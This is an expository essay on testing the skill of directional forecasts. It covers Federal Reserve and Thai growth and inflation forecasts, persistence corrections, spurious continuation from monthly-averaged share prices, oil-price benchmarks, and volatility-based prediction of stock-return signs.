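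The staff got the direction of inflation right 109 times, or 78%, while always saying "down" would have scored 52%. That margin is much larger than the one for output, where the forecasts beat always predicting the same direction by 7 points. But the Kuipers score, which does not reward guessing the more common direction, is higher for output (0.67) than for inflation (0.57).

The staff did worse when the economy was shrinking. They got both directions right 78% of the time when output rose, but in only 8 of 21 cases (38%) when it fell. Even their inflation calls were less accurate when output fell, at 62% compared with 81%. Accuracy matters most to a central bank around turning points, but Sinclair and colleagues note that forecasting may also be harder then, and that their method gives equal weight to every forecast.

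Forecasts of a quarter made in its last month are partly estimates of what has already happened, so forecasting further ahead is a harder test. The next table gives p-values from the Pesaran–Timmermann test. A lead of five months means that the forecast was made in the first month of the quarter before the one being forecast.

| Lead in months | Output | Inflation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
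| 1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | below 0.001 | 0.011 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.097 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.02 |

Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the inflation forecasts were not always valuable by themselves at longer leads, but that the joint pattern generally matched what the economy did. But a joint test can succeed because of only one of the variables. In the last-month table, if the staff had kept their skill at forecasting output but tossed a coin for inflation, they would still have got about 63 joint forecasts right, well above the 52 expected from guesswork. At four and five months, the joint p-values are close to those for output alone, so they give little reason to think that the inflation forecasts were better than they looked when tested separately.

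The tests also measure slightly different things when a table has more than two rows. The chi-squared test, the most common test for tables of counts, detects any relationship between forecasts and outcomes. A staff that always forecast "output up, inflation down" just before output fell and inflation rose would pass it easily, despite being wrong about both. The general version of the Pesaran–Timmermann test uses only the diagonal, which contains the correct forecasts. The chi-squared test is also unreliable when the expected counts are very small, and some cells of the four-by-four table would contain less than one forecast on average if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated.

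The four-month output forecasts have a p-value of 0.061 on the Pesaran–Timmermann test, but 0.017 on Fisher's test and 0.021 on a chi-squared test with a small-sample correction. This is puzzling because all three tests have the same null hypothesis in a two-by-two table, and the formula given earlier cannot produce a p-value higher than the chi-squared one. Sinclair and colleagues probably used the general version of the Pesaran–Timmermann test, which estimates the standard error from the observed table instead of assuming that calls and outcomes are unrelated. When falls are rare, a few correctly called falls can make that standard error much larger. The only output result that fell short of significance may therefore have done so because of the version of the test they chose.

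A later paper, *Jointly evaluating the Federal Reserve's forecasts of GDP growth and inflation* (Sinclair, Gamber and colleagues, 2012), judged the staff's forecasts by the size of the resulting policy mistake instead of by direction. It put the forecasts into the Taylor rule, a formula that recommends an interest rate based on inflation and output. On average, forecast errors would have moved the recommended rate about one percentage point from its intended level. Under this approach, errors can offset each other. The rule originally gives inflation a weight of 1.5 and output a weight of 0.5, so forecasting inflation 1 point too high and output 3% too low would leave the recommended rate unchanged. The four-by-four table might count the same forecast as wrong on both variables.

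### A simpler joint score, applied to Thailand

*A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, by Thitithep Sitthiyot and Kanyarat Holasut, avoids large tables by scoring each variable separately and combining the scores. They applied it to year-ahead forecasts of Thailand's growth and inflation that the country's central bank and two government agencies made between 2001 and 2021. A forecast was correct if growth or inflation moved in the predicted direction from the previous year's rate.

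| | Growth | Inflation | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Thailand | 18 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 0.62 |
| Fiscal Policy Office | 14 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0.53 |
| National Economic and Social Development Council | 15 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 0.39 |

The score for one variable runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guesswork. After some algebra, it turns out to be the correlation c from the Pesaran–Timmermann test multiplied by a factor that depends on how evenly calls and outcomes are split:

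S = c × ½ × [√x + √(1 − x)] × [√y + √(1 − y)]

The factor is 1 when both are evenly split, and falls towards ½ when one direction is rare. With scores S₁ and S₂ for two variables, the joint score is:

√{[(1 + S₁)² + (1 + S₂)²] ÷ 2} − 1

The method is easy to use, but I would not choose it over the four-by-four table when the individual forecasts are available.

The joint score does not depend on whether the correct growth and inflation forecasts fell in the same years. The Bank of Thailand could have been right on both variables in as few as 13 of the 21 years or as many as 16 and still scored 0.62. The averaging formula also favours forecasters who are much better on one variable than the other. Someone who was always right on growth and always wrong on inflation would score 0.41, while someone who guessed on both would score 0.

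Sitthiyot and Holasut chose their score over the Kuipers score because it distinguishes between perfect forecasts of rare and common events. But it gives the rare event the lower score. Perfect forecasts of 400 outcomes score 0.55 if the event occurs only once, and 1 if rises and falls are evenly split. This is strange, because they argue that forecasting something rare, such as a financial crisis, takes extraordinary skill. One event is little evidence of skill, but that doesn't justify the lower score, because perfectly forecasting 100 events in 40,000 outcomes would also score 0.55.

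A skill score can't replace a significance test. The development council's inflation score of 0.33 means, in the paper's terms, that its forecasts were 33% better than random forecasting, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14, so luck is a reasonable explanation. The Bank of Thailand's record is much stronger, with p-values of 0.002 for growth and 0.02 for inflation.

Even the central bank's growth record may reflect less foresight than those numbers suggest. Suppose that growth each year is an independent draw around a stable average. Growth will then tend to fall after a good year and rise after a bad one, so always predicting a return to the average gets the direction right 75% of the time. Thai growth behaved much like this. If years are independent, the standard deviation of yearly changes should be √2 times that of growth itself, or 1.41 × 3.2 = 4.5 percentage points, and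 the actual figure was 4.5. The three organisations were right about growth 86%, 74% and 71% of the time. A forecaster with 75% accuracy would match or beat the Bank of Thailand's 18 out of 21 about 19% of the time.

None of the tests in this section would catch this, because a forecast of a return to the average really is related to the outcome. It passes Merton's condition too, and it may be useful to someone who had not thought of it. But anyone paying for expert forecasts of whether growth will speed up should compare them with this rule as well as with the constant call. (The rule does need a good estimate of the average, which the forecasters may not have had in 2001.)

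Sitthiyot and Holasut also tried a stricter standard, which required a forecast to get the direction right and come within half a percentage point of the outcome. The Bank of Thailand's number of correct growth forecasts fell from 18 to 7. They concluded that by this standard the three organisations were at best little better than random. That conclusion seems too harsh, since a random forecaster would rarely come so close to the right number.

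### When directions persist

All the tests so far assume that the periods are independent. Changes in output are not, because output usually rises for years and then falls for several quarters in a row. Forecasts tend to come in runs too. If a forecaster switches to "down" at the start of a four-quarter recession and stays there, the table will show four correctly called falls, even though the forecaster made only one lucky decision.

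The 139 last-month forecasts in the Fed data cover only 128 quarters, so at least 11 of them share a quarter with another forecast. The 21 cases of falling output come mostly from the five recessions between 1966 and 1997. The staff correctly predicted 15 of these falls, but because the cases overlap and cluster, that is closer to a handful of independent successes than to 15.

If calls and outcomes are unrelated, the effective sample size is approximately:

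T ÷ [1 + 2 × (ρ₁φ₁ + ρ₂φ₂ + ρ₃φ₃ + …)]

Here ρₖ is the correlation between the directions of outcomes k periods apart, and φₖ is the same correlation for the calls. Because the formula multiplies the two, persistence is a problem only when both the calls and the outcomes have it, so a long expansion gives no unfair advantage to a forecaster who tosses a coin every quarter.

In their 2006 paper, Pesaran and Timmermann simulated unrelated series in which 80% of each period's distance from the average carried over to the next. Their 1992 test should have passed 5% of these worthless forecasts, but it passed 15% with 20 periods, 24% with 100 and 25% with 1,000. The formula above gives a divisor of about 2.7 for such series, so 100 periods contain about as much information as 37 independent ones, and 1,000 about as much as 370. More data did not help because the test overstates the amount of information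 by the same proportion at every length.

Their remedy, in work they published in its final form in 2009, starts from a regression. Let yₜ be 1 if the series rises in period t and 0 if it falls, and let xₜ be 1 if the forecaster says "up" and 0 otherwise. Then estimate:

yₜ = α + βxₜ + γyₜ₋₁ + δxₜ₋₁ + error

If β is zero, the forecast adds nothing. Without the last period's outcome and call, testing β would be almost the same as the Pesaran–Timmermann test. Including them means a forecast gets no credit for a run that was already under way. In the simulations with strong persistence, the test with both included passed between 4.6% and 6.8% of worthless forecasts. Correcting only the simple regression's standard errors worked less well, and passed 10% to 15% in the smaller samples.

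The correction slightly changes what counts as skill. In a persistent series, a forecaster who always repeats the latest direction will have a positive Kuipers score but show no skill in the regression, because the forecast is identical to yₜ₋₁. That is appropriate if readers can already see the latest direction. It may be too strict for output, since the official figure for the last quarter is published late and then revised.

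Persistence also makes real skill harder to detect. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated forecasts with a weak relationship to the outcome over 500 periods, equivalent to 125 years of quarterly data. The corrected test detected the relationship 82% of the time when the periods were independent, but only 43% of the time when the series were strongly persistent.

They then applied both versions to forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 1992 to mid-2005, of whether GDP growth would be above or below 3%. For the current year, the 1992 test gave strong evidence of skill. With the correction, the evidence was no longer significant at the 5% level. It remained significant when they divided growth into four ranges instead of two, so the forecasters seem to have had some skill that the two-way split missed. For the following year, neither version gave evidence of skill with the two-way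 split.

Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, likewise found that the chi-squared, Fisher and Pesaran–Timmermann tests pass far too many worthless forecasts when directions persist. They proposed a bootstrap, which generates many artificial samples from the data and measures how much the result varies among them. The artificial samples must preserve the runs in the original data, because shuffling the periods one by one would bring back the assumption of independence. Elsinger, in *Serial Correlation in Contingency Tables*, proposes a simpler adjustment to the chi-squared statistic, which works reasonably well for several kinds of persistence.

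Sinclair and colleagues used none of these corrections. If the Fed data were as persistent as the strongest simulation, their test statistics would be too large by a factor of √2.7, or about 1.6. Correcting for this would still leave a statistic of about 5 for the last-month output forecasts, so the evidence that the staff could recognise a fall in output while it was happening is secure. At a lead of five months, the p-value for output would rise from 0.015 to above 0.05, and the evidence that the staff could predict a fall in the next quarter would no longer be significant.

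## Runs in monthly prices: how averaged data create false directional skill

The simplest directional forecast is that a price will keep moving the way it last moved. In 1937 Alfred Cowles and Herbert Jones tested this using 1,200 monthly figures for US share prices from 1836 to 1935. Cowles recounted in a 1944 paper that 748 monthly changes continued the previous month's direction and 450 reversed it. Always predicting continuation would therefore have been right 62.4% of the time.

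Luck can't explain this result, even allowing for the choice of interval. A coin tossed 1,198 times would give 599 continuations on average, with a standard deviation of ½ × √1,198 = 17.3, so 748 is 8.6 standard deviations too high. Cowles and Jones tried 27 intervals, from 20 minutes to ten years, and Cowles later admitted that they chose one month with hindsight, but even the best of 27 coin-tossing records would hardly ever show an excess half as large.

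Campbell, Lo and MacKinlay (1997), in *The Econometrics of Financial Markets*, quote the pair's verdict that such results were "conclusive evidence of structure in stock prices". (Some later writers have cited the 1937 paper as showing that share prices are random, which Dimand and Veloce point out is the opposite of what it reported.)

Most of the structure probably came from using the average price over each month instead of the price on a particular day. In 1944 Cowles described the trading rule based on the result as buying "after prices for a month averaged higher" than in the month before. Monthly averages tend to keep moving in the same direction even when prices don't.

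### One jump, two rises

Suppose a share costs 100 until the middle of February, jumps to 110 and then stays there.

| | Average for the month | Price at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 |
| February | 105 | 110 |
| March | 110 | 110 |

The monthly average rose twice even though the price rose only once. Someone who saw February's rise and predicted another would have been right about the average, although the price did not change in March.

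Real prices move every day, and most of these moves affect two successive changes in the average. A page from San José State University explains that this overlap makes the changes correlated even if the daily moves are independent. The arithmetic is easiest with months of only two trading days. Let u₂ be the price change from day 1 to day 2, u₃ the change from day 2 to day 3, and so on. Then:

change in average, month 1 to month 2 = ½u₂ + u₃ + ½u₄

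change in average, month 2 to month 3 = ½u₄ + u₅ + ½u₆

Both lines include half of u₄. If the daily changes are independent and each has a variance of 1, each line has a variance of ¼ + 1 + ¼ = 1.5. The covariance is ½ × ½ = 0.25, so the correlation is 0.25 ÷ 1.5 = 0.167.

Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, solved the problem for averages of any length. Hallerbach (2000), in *Cross- and Auto-Correlation Effects Arising From Averaging*, gives the result for a month with d trading days:

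correlation = (d² − 1) ÷ [2 × (2d² + 1)]

This correlation is 0.235 for a five-day week and 0.249 for a month of 21 trading days, and it never goes above 0.25. Only neighbouring changes are correlated, so the change from January to February helps to predict the change from February to March, but not the one after that.

### From a correlation to a hit rate

To compare Working's result with the 62.4%, we need to convert a correlation into a hit rate. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both average zero and are jointly normal, which means roughly that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud, densest in the middle. If their correlation is ρ, then:

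hit rate = ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. To see where this comes from, let x be the forecast and write the outcome as ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × z, where z is independent noise and both x and z have a standard deviation of 1. On a plot of x against z, the points spread out equally in every direction. The forecast changes sign across one line through the centre and the outcome changes sign across another. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ), so the two wedges in which the signs disagree cover a share arccos(ρ) ÷ π of the circle. The rest of the circle is the hit rate, which simplifies to the formula above.

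| Correlation | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 0.25 | 58.0% |
| 0.38 | 62.4% |
| 0.50 | 66.7% |

Predicting that the monthly average will next move in the same direction as it last did gives a hit rate of 58.0% when successive changes have a correlation of 0.25. Averaging therefore accounts for about 8 of the 12.4 percentage points by which Cowles and Jones's result exceeded 50%. It would produce about 695 continuations in their sample. They counted 53 more, a difference of about three standard errors, so something else probably contributed.

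The exact kind of average may matter. Compilers of early share indexes often had only the highest and lowest price of each month, and used the midpoint between them. Midpoints create even more false continuation than full averages. For a random walk that moves continuously, the correlation between successive changes in monthly midpoints is:

(ln 2 − ½) ÷ (2 − 2 × ln 2) = 0.31

This means a hit rate of about 60%, or 721 continuations. If Cowles and Jones's figures were all midpoints, the remaining excess would be 27 continuations, about 1.6 standard errors, which luck could explain.

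A longer record would not have exposed the mistake. With 1,198 pairs of changes, a hit rate of 58% is 5.6 standard errors above 50%, and with 12,000 pairs it would be more than 17. The hit rate would stay near 58%, with a smaller margin of error, even though nobody could predict the underlying price. The corrections for overlapping forecasts in earlier sections wouldn't help either, because they widen the margin of error without changing the hit rate.

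### Was it just a rising market?

Paul Cootner, who edited a well-known 1964 collection of papers on share prices, had another explanation for the excess of continuations. In a passage reprinted in Reading the Markets' *Cootner, The Random Character of Stock Market Prices, III* (2014), he attributed it to the market's long-term rise. A market that usually rises will often rise twice in a row.

This works better for years than for months. If a share p of periods are rises, and the periods are independent, the chance that two neighbouring periods have the same direction is:

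p² + (1 − p)²

Rises would have to make up 75% of months for the chance of a continuation to reach 62.5%. If they made up 55%, which is more plausible for that century, the chance would be only 50.5%.

For yearly changes, Campbell and colleagues assume an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 21%, which are roughly right for US shares in the late twentieth century. The market would then rise in about 65% of years, with 1.19 continuations for every reversal. Cowles and Jones's yearly index of railroad shares had a ratio of 1.17. With 99 yearly returns, the standard error of that ratio is about 0.25, so it is also consistent with the ratio of 1 expected from a coin toss. The monthly ratio was 748 ÷ 450, or 1.66, and a rising market can explain very little of that.

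### What remained in 1960

Cowles published his own revision in the same journal issue as Working's note. Campbell and colleagues report that he still found more continuations than reversals after correcting for averaging, but concluded that they would give no "more than negligible profits" after brokerage costs. In 1944 he had estimated the gain at 6.7% a year after such costs, with a loss in one year out of three.

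Averaging could have produced most of that earlier profit too. Suppose share prices follow a random walk with a monthly standard deviation of 4%, and imagine a trader who can buy and sell at each month's average price, betting on a rise after a rise and on a fall after a fall. Changes in the averages have a standard deviation about 18% smaller than changes in month-end prices, or 3.3%. The trader's average gain is the correlation times this standard deviation times √(2/π), the average size of a normal variable relative to its standard deviation:

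0.25 × 3.3% × 0.80 = 0.65% a month

That is nearly 8% a year before brokerage, from unpredictable prices, but no trader could earn it. In the example above, a trader who learned at the end of February that the average had risen to 105 would have had to pay 110 and would have made nothing in March.

The continuation that survived Cowles's correction may not all be real either. An index is an average across shares as well as, sometimes, across days. Brealey (1969), in *An Introduction to Risk and Return from Common Stocks*, reviews several studies that looked at single shares and indexes separately:

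| | Average correlation of successive changes | Implied hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 single shares, monthly, 1927–1960 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| 29 single shares, weekly, 1951–1958 | −0.06 | 48.1% |
| Index of 25 of those 29 shares, weekly | 0.15 | 54.8% |
| Dow Jones average, daily, 1952–1963 | 0.11 | 53.5% |

The hit rates come from the arcsine formula and ignore any upward trend. Brealey offers two explanations for the difference. Averaging across shares cancels out the movements specific to each company, so the index may reveal a real tendency for the market as a whole to continue in the same direction. Or the index may combine prices from trades at different times. If good news arrives late in the day, some shares have already had their last trade and their prices won't reflect it until the next day, so the index rises on both days, which is the same effect as the February jump on a smaller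 scale.

### Averages in modern data

The obvious remedy is to use prices from a fixed point in each month, such as the last trading day. This isn't always possible with old data. Later researchers reworked Cowles's monthly share index to provide month-end estimates, but these begin in 1885, half a century after Cowles and Jones's sample starts.

Monthly averages are still common. Hallerbach notes that the Federal Reserve's standard release of US interest rates reports weekly, monthly and annual figures as averages of business days. In *Stochastic Properties of Time-Averaged Financial Data*, Wilson, Jones and Lundstrum (2001) measure the biases that averaging creates, using the S&P 500 index from 1957 to 2001, and warn that researchers often use averaged data without acknowledging them.

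If only averages are available, Hallerbach suggests removing the false correlation with a filter:

corrected change = change in average − 0.267 × previous corrected change

The value 0.267 is correct for a month of 21 trading days with independent daily price changes. The filter removes the correlation caused by averaging, but it can't recover the information lost.

Averaging loses information, which can make real directional skill look smaller. Suppose changes in interest rates and share prices have a correlation of 0.5, so their signs match two-thirds of the time. If a researcher compares month-end share prices with monthly average interest rates, the correlation falls to 0.32 by Hallerbach's formula, and the signs match only 60% of the time. If both series are averages over the same days, the correlation stays at 0.5.

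### Oil prices and the wrong starting point

Economists who forecast the real (inflation-adjusted) price of oil usually forecast a monthly average. They often compare their forecasts with a no-change forecast that repeats last month's average. This benchmark ignores the latest daily price, which is publicly available.

Suppose oil averaged $70 in January but ended the month at $76. If the price simply stayed at $76, February's average would be $6 higher than January's. A forecaster could confidently predict a rise in the average without knowing anything about what would happen in February. We can split the change into two parts:

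change in average = (latest price − last month's average) + (next month's average − latest price)

The forecaster already knows the first part. If daily prices follow a random walk and each month has 21 trading days, this part accounts for 46% of the variance of the change. Its correlation with the whole change is √0.46 = 0.68, and the arcsine formula gives a hit rate of 74%.

The same calculation works for longer horizons. The table shows how well someone would do by always predicting that oil will stay at its latest daily price, if the scorer measures direction and error against last month's average.

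| Months ahead | Hit rate | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 46% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% |
| 6 | 58% | 5% |
| 12 | 55% | 3% |
| 24 | 54% | 1% |

This person is forecasting no change, so the forecast should have no direction. It has one only because the scorer measures the change from a different number. If the scorer also measures from the latest price, the 74% disappears.

These figures make some published results less impressive. In *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World*, Baumeister and Kilian (2013) combined several forecasting models and tested them on about 20 years of data, at horizons of up to two years. The combinations reduced the mean squared error by up to 18% compared with the usual no-change forecast, and had directional accuracy as high as 77%. If that score were for forecasts one month ahead, it would be only 3 percentage points better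 than knowing the latest price. At a year or more ahead, knowing the latest price could explain only a small part of it. But luck could then have a much larger effect, because 20 years contain only about ten separate two-year periods.

*Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited* (Ellwanger and Snudden, 2023) compared the two benchmarks directly. The end-of-month price predicted the real price of oil up to a year ahead significantly better than the monthly average did. One month ahead, it also beat every existing forecast that had beaten last month's average. Those forecasts had therefore beaten a benchmark that was missing several weeks of news, but they reflected that news less well than the latest price did.

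One possible reason is that the models used monthly averages as inputs. In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden estimated models with end-of-period prices instead. The forecasts improved by an unprecedented amount but still couldn't beat the end-of-month no-change forecast.

As with Treasury-bill futures, the starting point can determine whether a forecast counts as right. If a model predicts that oil will average $78 in February and it actually averages $74, the model was right to predict a rise from January's average of $70 but wrong to predict a rise from the latest price of $76. Someone deciding whether to buy oil now or later needs the second comparison.

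Forecasting the end-of-month price is a stricter test, because no part of the change is known in advance. At almost all horizons, forecast combinations that do well on monthly averages show no significant directional accuracy on end-of-month prices. They also do not significantly improve investors' results when used to guide trading or hedging.

Some predictability may remain at longer horizons. In *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025) re-examined a 2012 study by Baumeister and Kilian, whose best forecasts had reduced the mean squared error by 25% one month ahead and 24% three months ahead. The one-month reduction is well below the 46% available from the latest price. The three-month reduction is twice the 12% in the table, so a pure random walk would not account for it. But when Benyo and colleagues compared the models with the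 end-of-month price, they found no consistently significant improvement at short horizons. Only forecasts based on oil futures consistently did better, and only at longer horizons.

Monthly averages can still be the right thing to forecast. An airline that buys fuel every day pays close to the monthly average, and it may want to know whether next month's bill will be higher than this month's. A forecast with a 74% hit rate is useful for that, but the airline can make one for free from today's oil price. A forecaster who charges for directional calls should have to beat that free forecast on the same dates.

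## Stock returns and volatility: predicting the sign without predicting the average

When share prices are taken on fixed dates instead of averaged, the last change does little to predict the next one. The size of the next change is easier to predict, because calm months tend to follow calm months and turbulent months tend to follow turbulent ones. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that predictable volatility makes the direction of returns partly predictable too, even if the expected return never changes, as long as it isn't zero.

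### Why calm markets rise more often

Suppose that monthly returns follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is called the volatility. Then:

chance of a rise = Φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table uses a mean return of 0.6% a month.

| Volatility | Chance of a rise | Chance of a rise above 3% | Chance of a fall below −3% |
|---|---|---|---|
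| 2% | 61.8% | 11.5% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 56.0% | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| 8% | 53.0% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

The expected return is 0.6% in every row. In a calm month, that is large compared with the usual move, so it turns many small falls into small rises. In a volatile month, it makes little difference. If the mean were zero, half of the curve would lie above zero however wide it was, so volatility would not help predict direction.

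The effect also depends on the horizon. The mean return grows in proportion to the length of the period, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that length. Over one day, the mean is tiny compared with the volatility, so the chance of a rise is always close to 50%. Over ten years, a rise is very likely, but today's volatility is little help in predicting the average volatility of the decade.

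For example, suppose that monthly volatility is normally 4% but is now either 2% or 8%, and that the gap between the current variance and its normal level shrinks by 20% each month.

| Horizon | Chance of a rise if calm now | Chance of a rise if volatile now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 52.6% | 50.7% | 2 points |
| One month | 61.8% | 53.0% | 9 points |
| Three months | 66.1% | 55.6% | 11 points |
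| One year | 73.1% | 63.8% | 9 points |
| Ten years | 95.3% | 93.9% | 1 point |

Real returns are not symmetric, which gives a second way to predict direction. Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, report that monthly US returns from 1980 to mid-2004 had a skewness of −0.84. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution, and a negative value usually means that the largest falls are bigger than the largest rises. A few large falls pull the average down, so most months are better than average. When the mean is zero, a standard approximation gives:

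chance of a rise ≈ ½ − 0.066 × skewness

With a skewness of −0.84, the market would rise about 55.6% of the time even if its average return were zero. If skewness changes predictably, so does the chance of a rise.

### Why the best call is still "up"

If the average return μ is positive and returns are symmetric, the chance of a rise never drops below 50%, however volatile the market becomes. So the best forecast of the sign is "up" every month.

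Suppose each volatility in the first table occurs in a third of months. A forecaster who knew every month's volatility exactly and always made the likelier call would be right 56.9% of the time, the same as someone who knew nothing and always said "up". The forecaster's Kuipers score would be zero and the Pesaran–Timmermann test would be undefined, so a two-by-two table would not reveal the forecaster's knowledge of volatility.

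The forecaster could show this knowledge by saying "up" only when the chance of a rise was above 55%. That cutoff might suit an investor with high costs, just as a cutoff of 42% suited the company choosing between fixed and floating interest. The forecaster would then say "down" in the volatile months and be right in only 47% of them. The hit rate would fall to 54.9%, but the Kuipers score would rise to 0.05.

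Stating probabilities avoids this trade-off, but the differences between the probabilities are too small to verify easily. The forecaster's probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.07 with the outcomes. Detecting that correlation with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level would take about 1,100 months of data, or more than 90 years.

The chance of a rise above 3% varies from 11.5% to 38.2%, a much wider range than the chance of any rise, but the best yes-or-no forecast is still always the same, this time "no". The best forecast does change if the forecaster can choose among a large rise, a large fall and a small move. In calm months, a move of less than 3% either way has a probability of 85%, while in the most volatile months a large rise is the most likely of the three.

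If someone really can beat the constant call on share prices, volatility forecasts alone can't explain it. They must also be predicting changes in the expected return, or using skewness. For example, a market with a mean of 0.6%, a volatility of 8% and a skewness of +0.84 would rise only about 47% of the time, so "down" would be the better call.

### Twenty stock indexes

Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues tested the idea on share indexes for 17 countries, Europe, the Far East and the world. They used daily data from 1980 to forecast returns one, two and three months ahead between January 1994 and June 2004. At each date they estimated their models using only earlier data.

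They measured volatility by adding up squared daily returns, and predicted it from its past values. These forecasts worked fairly well, accounting for at least 40% of the variance in the logarithm of volatility in more than half of the cases. One model turned the volatility forecast into a probability of a rise, and an extended model allowed for skewness and unusually frequent extreme returns. The benchmark probability was the share of earlier periods in which the index had risen.

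The forecasts of direction were much less successful. On the usual score for probabilities, based on squared errors, the two models beat the benchmark in only 18 of 120 comparisons. Christoffersen and colleagues also used a score based on absolute errors, and on that score the models beat the benchmark 56 times, mostly by very small margins.

The squared score is a better guide than the absolute score, because exaggerating the probabilities can improve the absolute score. Judging by the published scores, the US index rose in about 62% of the test months. Forecasting a 100% chance of a rise every month would have given an average absolute error of about 0.38, lower than the benchmark's 0.469 and the extended model's 0.465.

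The models looked better in the calmest third of months. For the US at one month, the extended model's squared score was 11% better than the benchmark's. But the researchers seem to have sorted the months by the volatility that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Their scores imply that the US index rose in about 83% of the calm months, 62% of the middle group and 40% of the volatile months. The 40% figure doesn't fit a model in which returns are symmetric around a constant positive mean, because the chance of a rise would then stay above 50% at any level of volatility.

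One likely reason is that crashes make months volatile, so choosing calm months with hindsight leaves out many of the large falls. Another is that the test period contained a long rise in share prices followed by a long fall, so it had few independent episodes.

Consistent with the theory, the models did worst in Japan, Singapore and the Far East, where average returns were among the lowest. The mean should matter more over three months than over one, but the models' performance relative to the benchmark improved at the longer horizon in fewer than half of the markets. The 20 indexes overlap and tend to move together, so they provide far fewer than 20 independent tests.

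### Testing the series instead of the forecaster

If one forecaster fails a test of directional skill, another might still predict the same series. Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, therefore designed a test of the series itself, to determine whether the chance that a return will exceed some threshold depends on past returns.

They recorded a 1 for each day on which the return exceeded the threshold and a 0 for every other day. They then tested for any relationship, linear or nonlinear, between these numbers and earlier returns over many days at once. They also tested for links with particular features of the past, such as the returns themselves or their squares, which measure volatility. A positive result means the direction is predictable in principle, but it doesn't provide a forecasting method or a hit rate.

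Hong and Chung applied the tests to daily returns, minus the interest rate on Treasury bills, for four US share indexes and a futures contract on the S&P 500. The longest series covered 10,047 days, from 1962 to 2001. Direction was predictable in all five series. Past volatility helped to predict whether returns would be above or below zero only for the NASDAQ index, but it usually helped to predict moves of more than one standard deviation.

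Christoffersen and Diebold's result would lead us to expect this. The S&P 500's daily return averaged 0.004% above the interest rate, with a standard deviation of 0.869%. If returns were normally distributed, the chance of a positive return would be 50.2%, and halving the volatility would raise it only to 50.4%.

Past returns and their signs did help predict whether the next return would be positive. Volatility can't explain that. The expected return may change over time, but the result may also reflect old prices in the index, a problem Brealey pointed out. Successive daily returns had a correlation of 0.09 for the S&P 500 index, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 53% by the arcsine formula. For the futures contract, which has a single market price, the correlation was −0.02. But old prices probably aren't the whole explanation, since the futures also failed the test for unpredictability.

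The cross-quantilogram is a later method that also needs no forecasting model. *The Cross-Quantilogram* (2014) applies it to 2,717 daily S&P 500 returns and likewise finds that past variance helps predict them.

Hong and Chung then tried to use this predictability to make forecasts. For the Dow Jones average, they tested five models and two combinations of them on 2,015 days from 1994 to 2001. Always predicting "up" was right on 53.1% of days, while the models and combinations were right on 51.5% to 53.5%. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so these hit rates give no good reason to prefer any of them to always predicting "up".

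One combination had a hit rate of only 51.8%, but an investor who held shares only when it signalled "up" would have had a Sharpe ratio of 1.04, compared with 0.45 for holding shares all the time. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The combination signalled "up" only when its probability of a rise was above 51%, the share of rises in the earlier data. A cutoff above 50% can lower the hit rate but help an investor avoid bad days, as in the example above.

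This is only weak evidence that anyone could have made money, because the Sharpe ratios ignore trading costs. The strategy also assumes that investors can trade at the index's closing value, which is impossible if some of the prices in the index are out of date.

### Predicting the size of the move and then its sign

Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, use volatility differently. Their model first predicts the size of next month's return, ignoring its sign. It then estimates the chance that a return of each possible size would be positive, and averages over all the sizes to get an expected return.

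An invented example in the paper shows why separating sign from size might help. One variable determines the sign of the return, and another, unrelated variable determines its size. Together they predict the return perfectly, but an ordinary linear regression leaves 59.5% of the variance unexplained because it makes no use of the variable that determines size. The regression's forecasts always have the correct sign, so its hit rate of 100% would give no indication of this weakness.

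Brou and Luger tested their approach on monthly S&P 500 returns minus the interest rate. They used the 400 months up to May 1981 to choose among eight financial predictors, and the next 487 months to test the forecasts. Their forecasts were substantially better than those of linear regression, both statistically and for a simulated investor. They were about as good as those of an earlier method that also separated sign from size.

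The short-term interest rate was the most useful predictor of direction. Its correlation was −0.143 with the sign of the next return and −0.097 with the return itself. These results are hard to count as evidence for Christoffersen and Diebold's mechanism, because the interest rate may predict the average return as well as volatility.

Brou and Luger also found some support for using direction to choose a model. They selected predictors by how well the forecasts separated months with positive returns from months with negative ones. When they selected by squared error instead, the later forecasts were worse, particularly for linear regression.

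### Does this conflict with market efficiency?

Hong and Chung call a market efficient if past returns don't help predict the average of future returns. By that definition, Christoffersen and Diebold's result is compatible with efficiency. In the first table, the expected return is 0.6% a month in both calm and volatile months, so an investor who sold shares in volatile months would give up the same expected return as one who sold in calm months.

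The investor could still use the volatility forecast to manage risk. Suppose the 0.6% is the return above the interest rate and the three levels of volatility are equally common. Someone who doubled their usual holding in calm months and halved it in volatile ones would earn an average of 0.7% a month with a volatility of about 4%, compared with 0.6% and 5.3% for someone who kept the same holding throughout.

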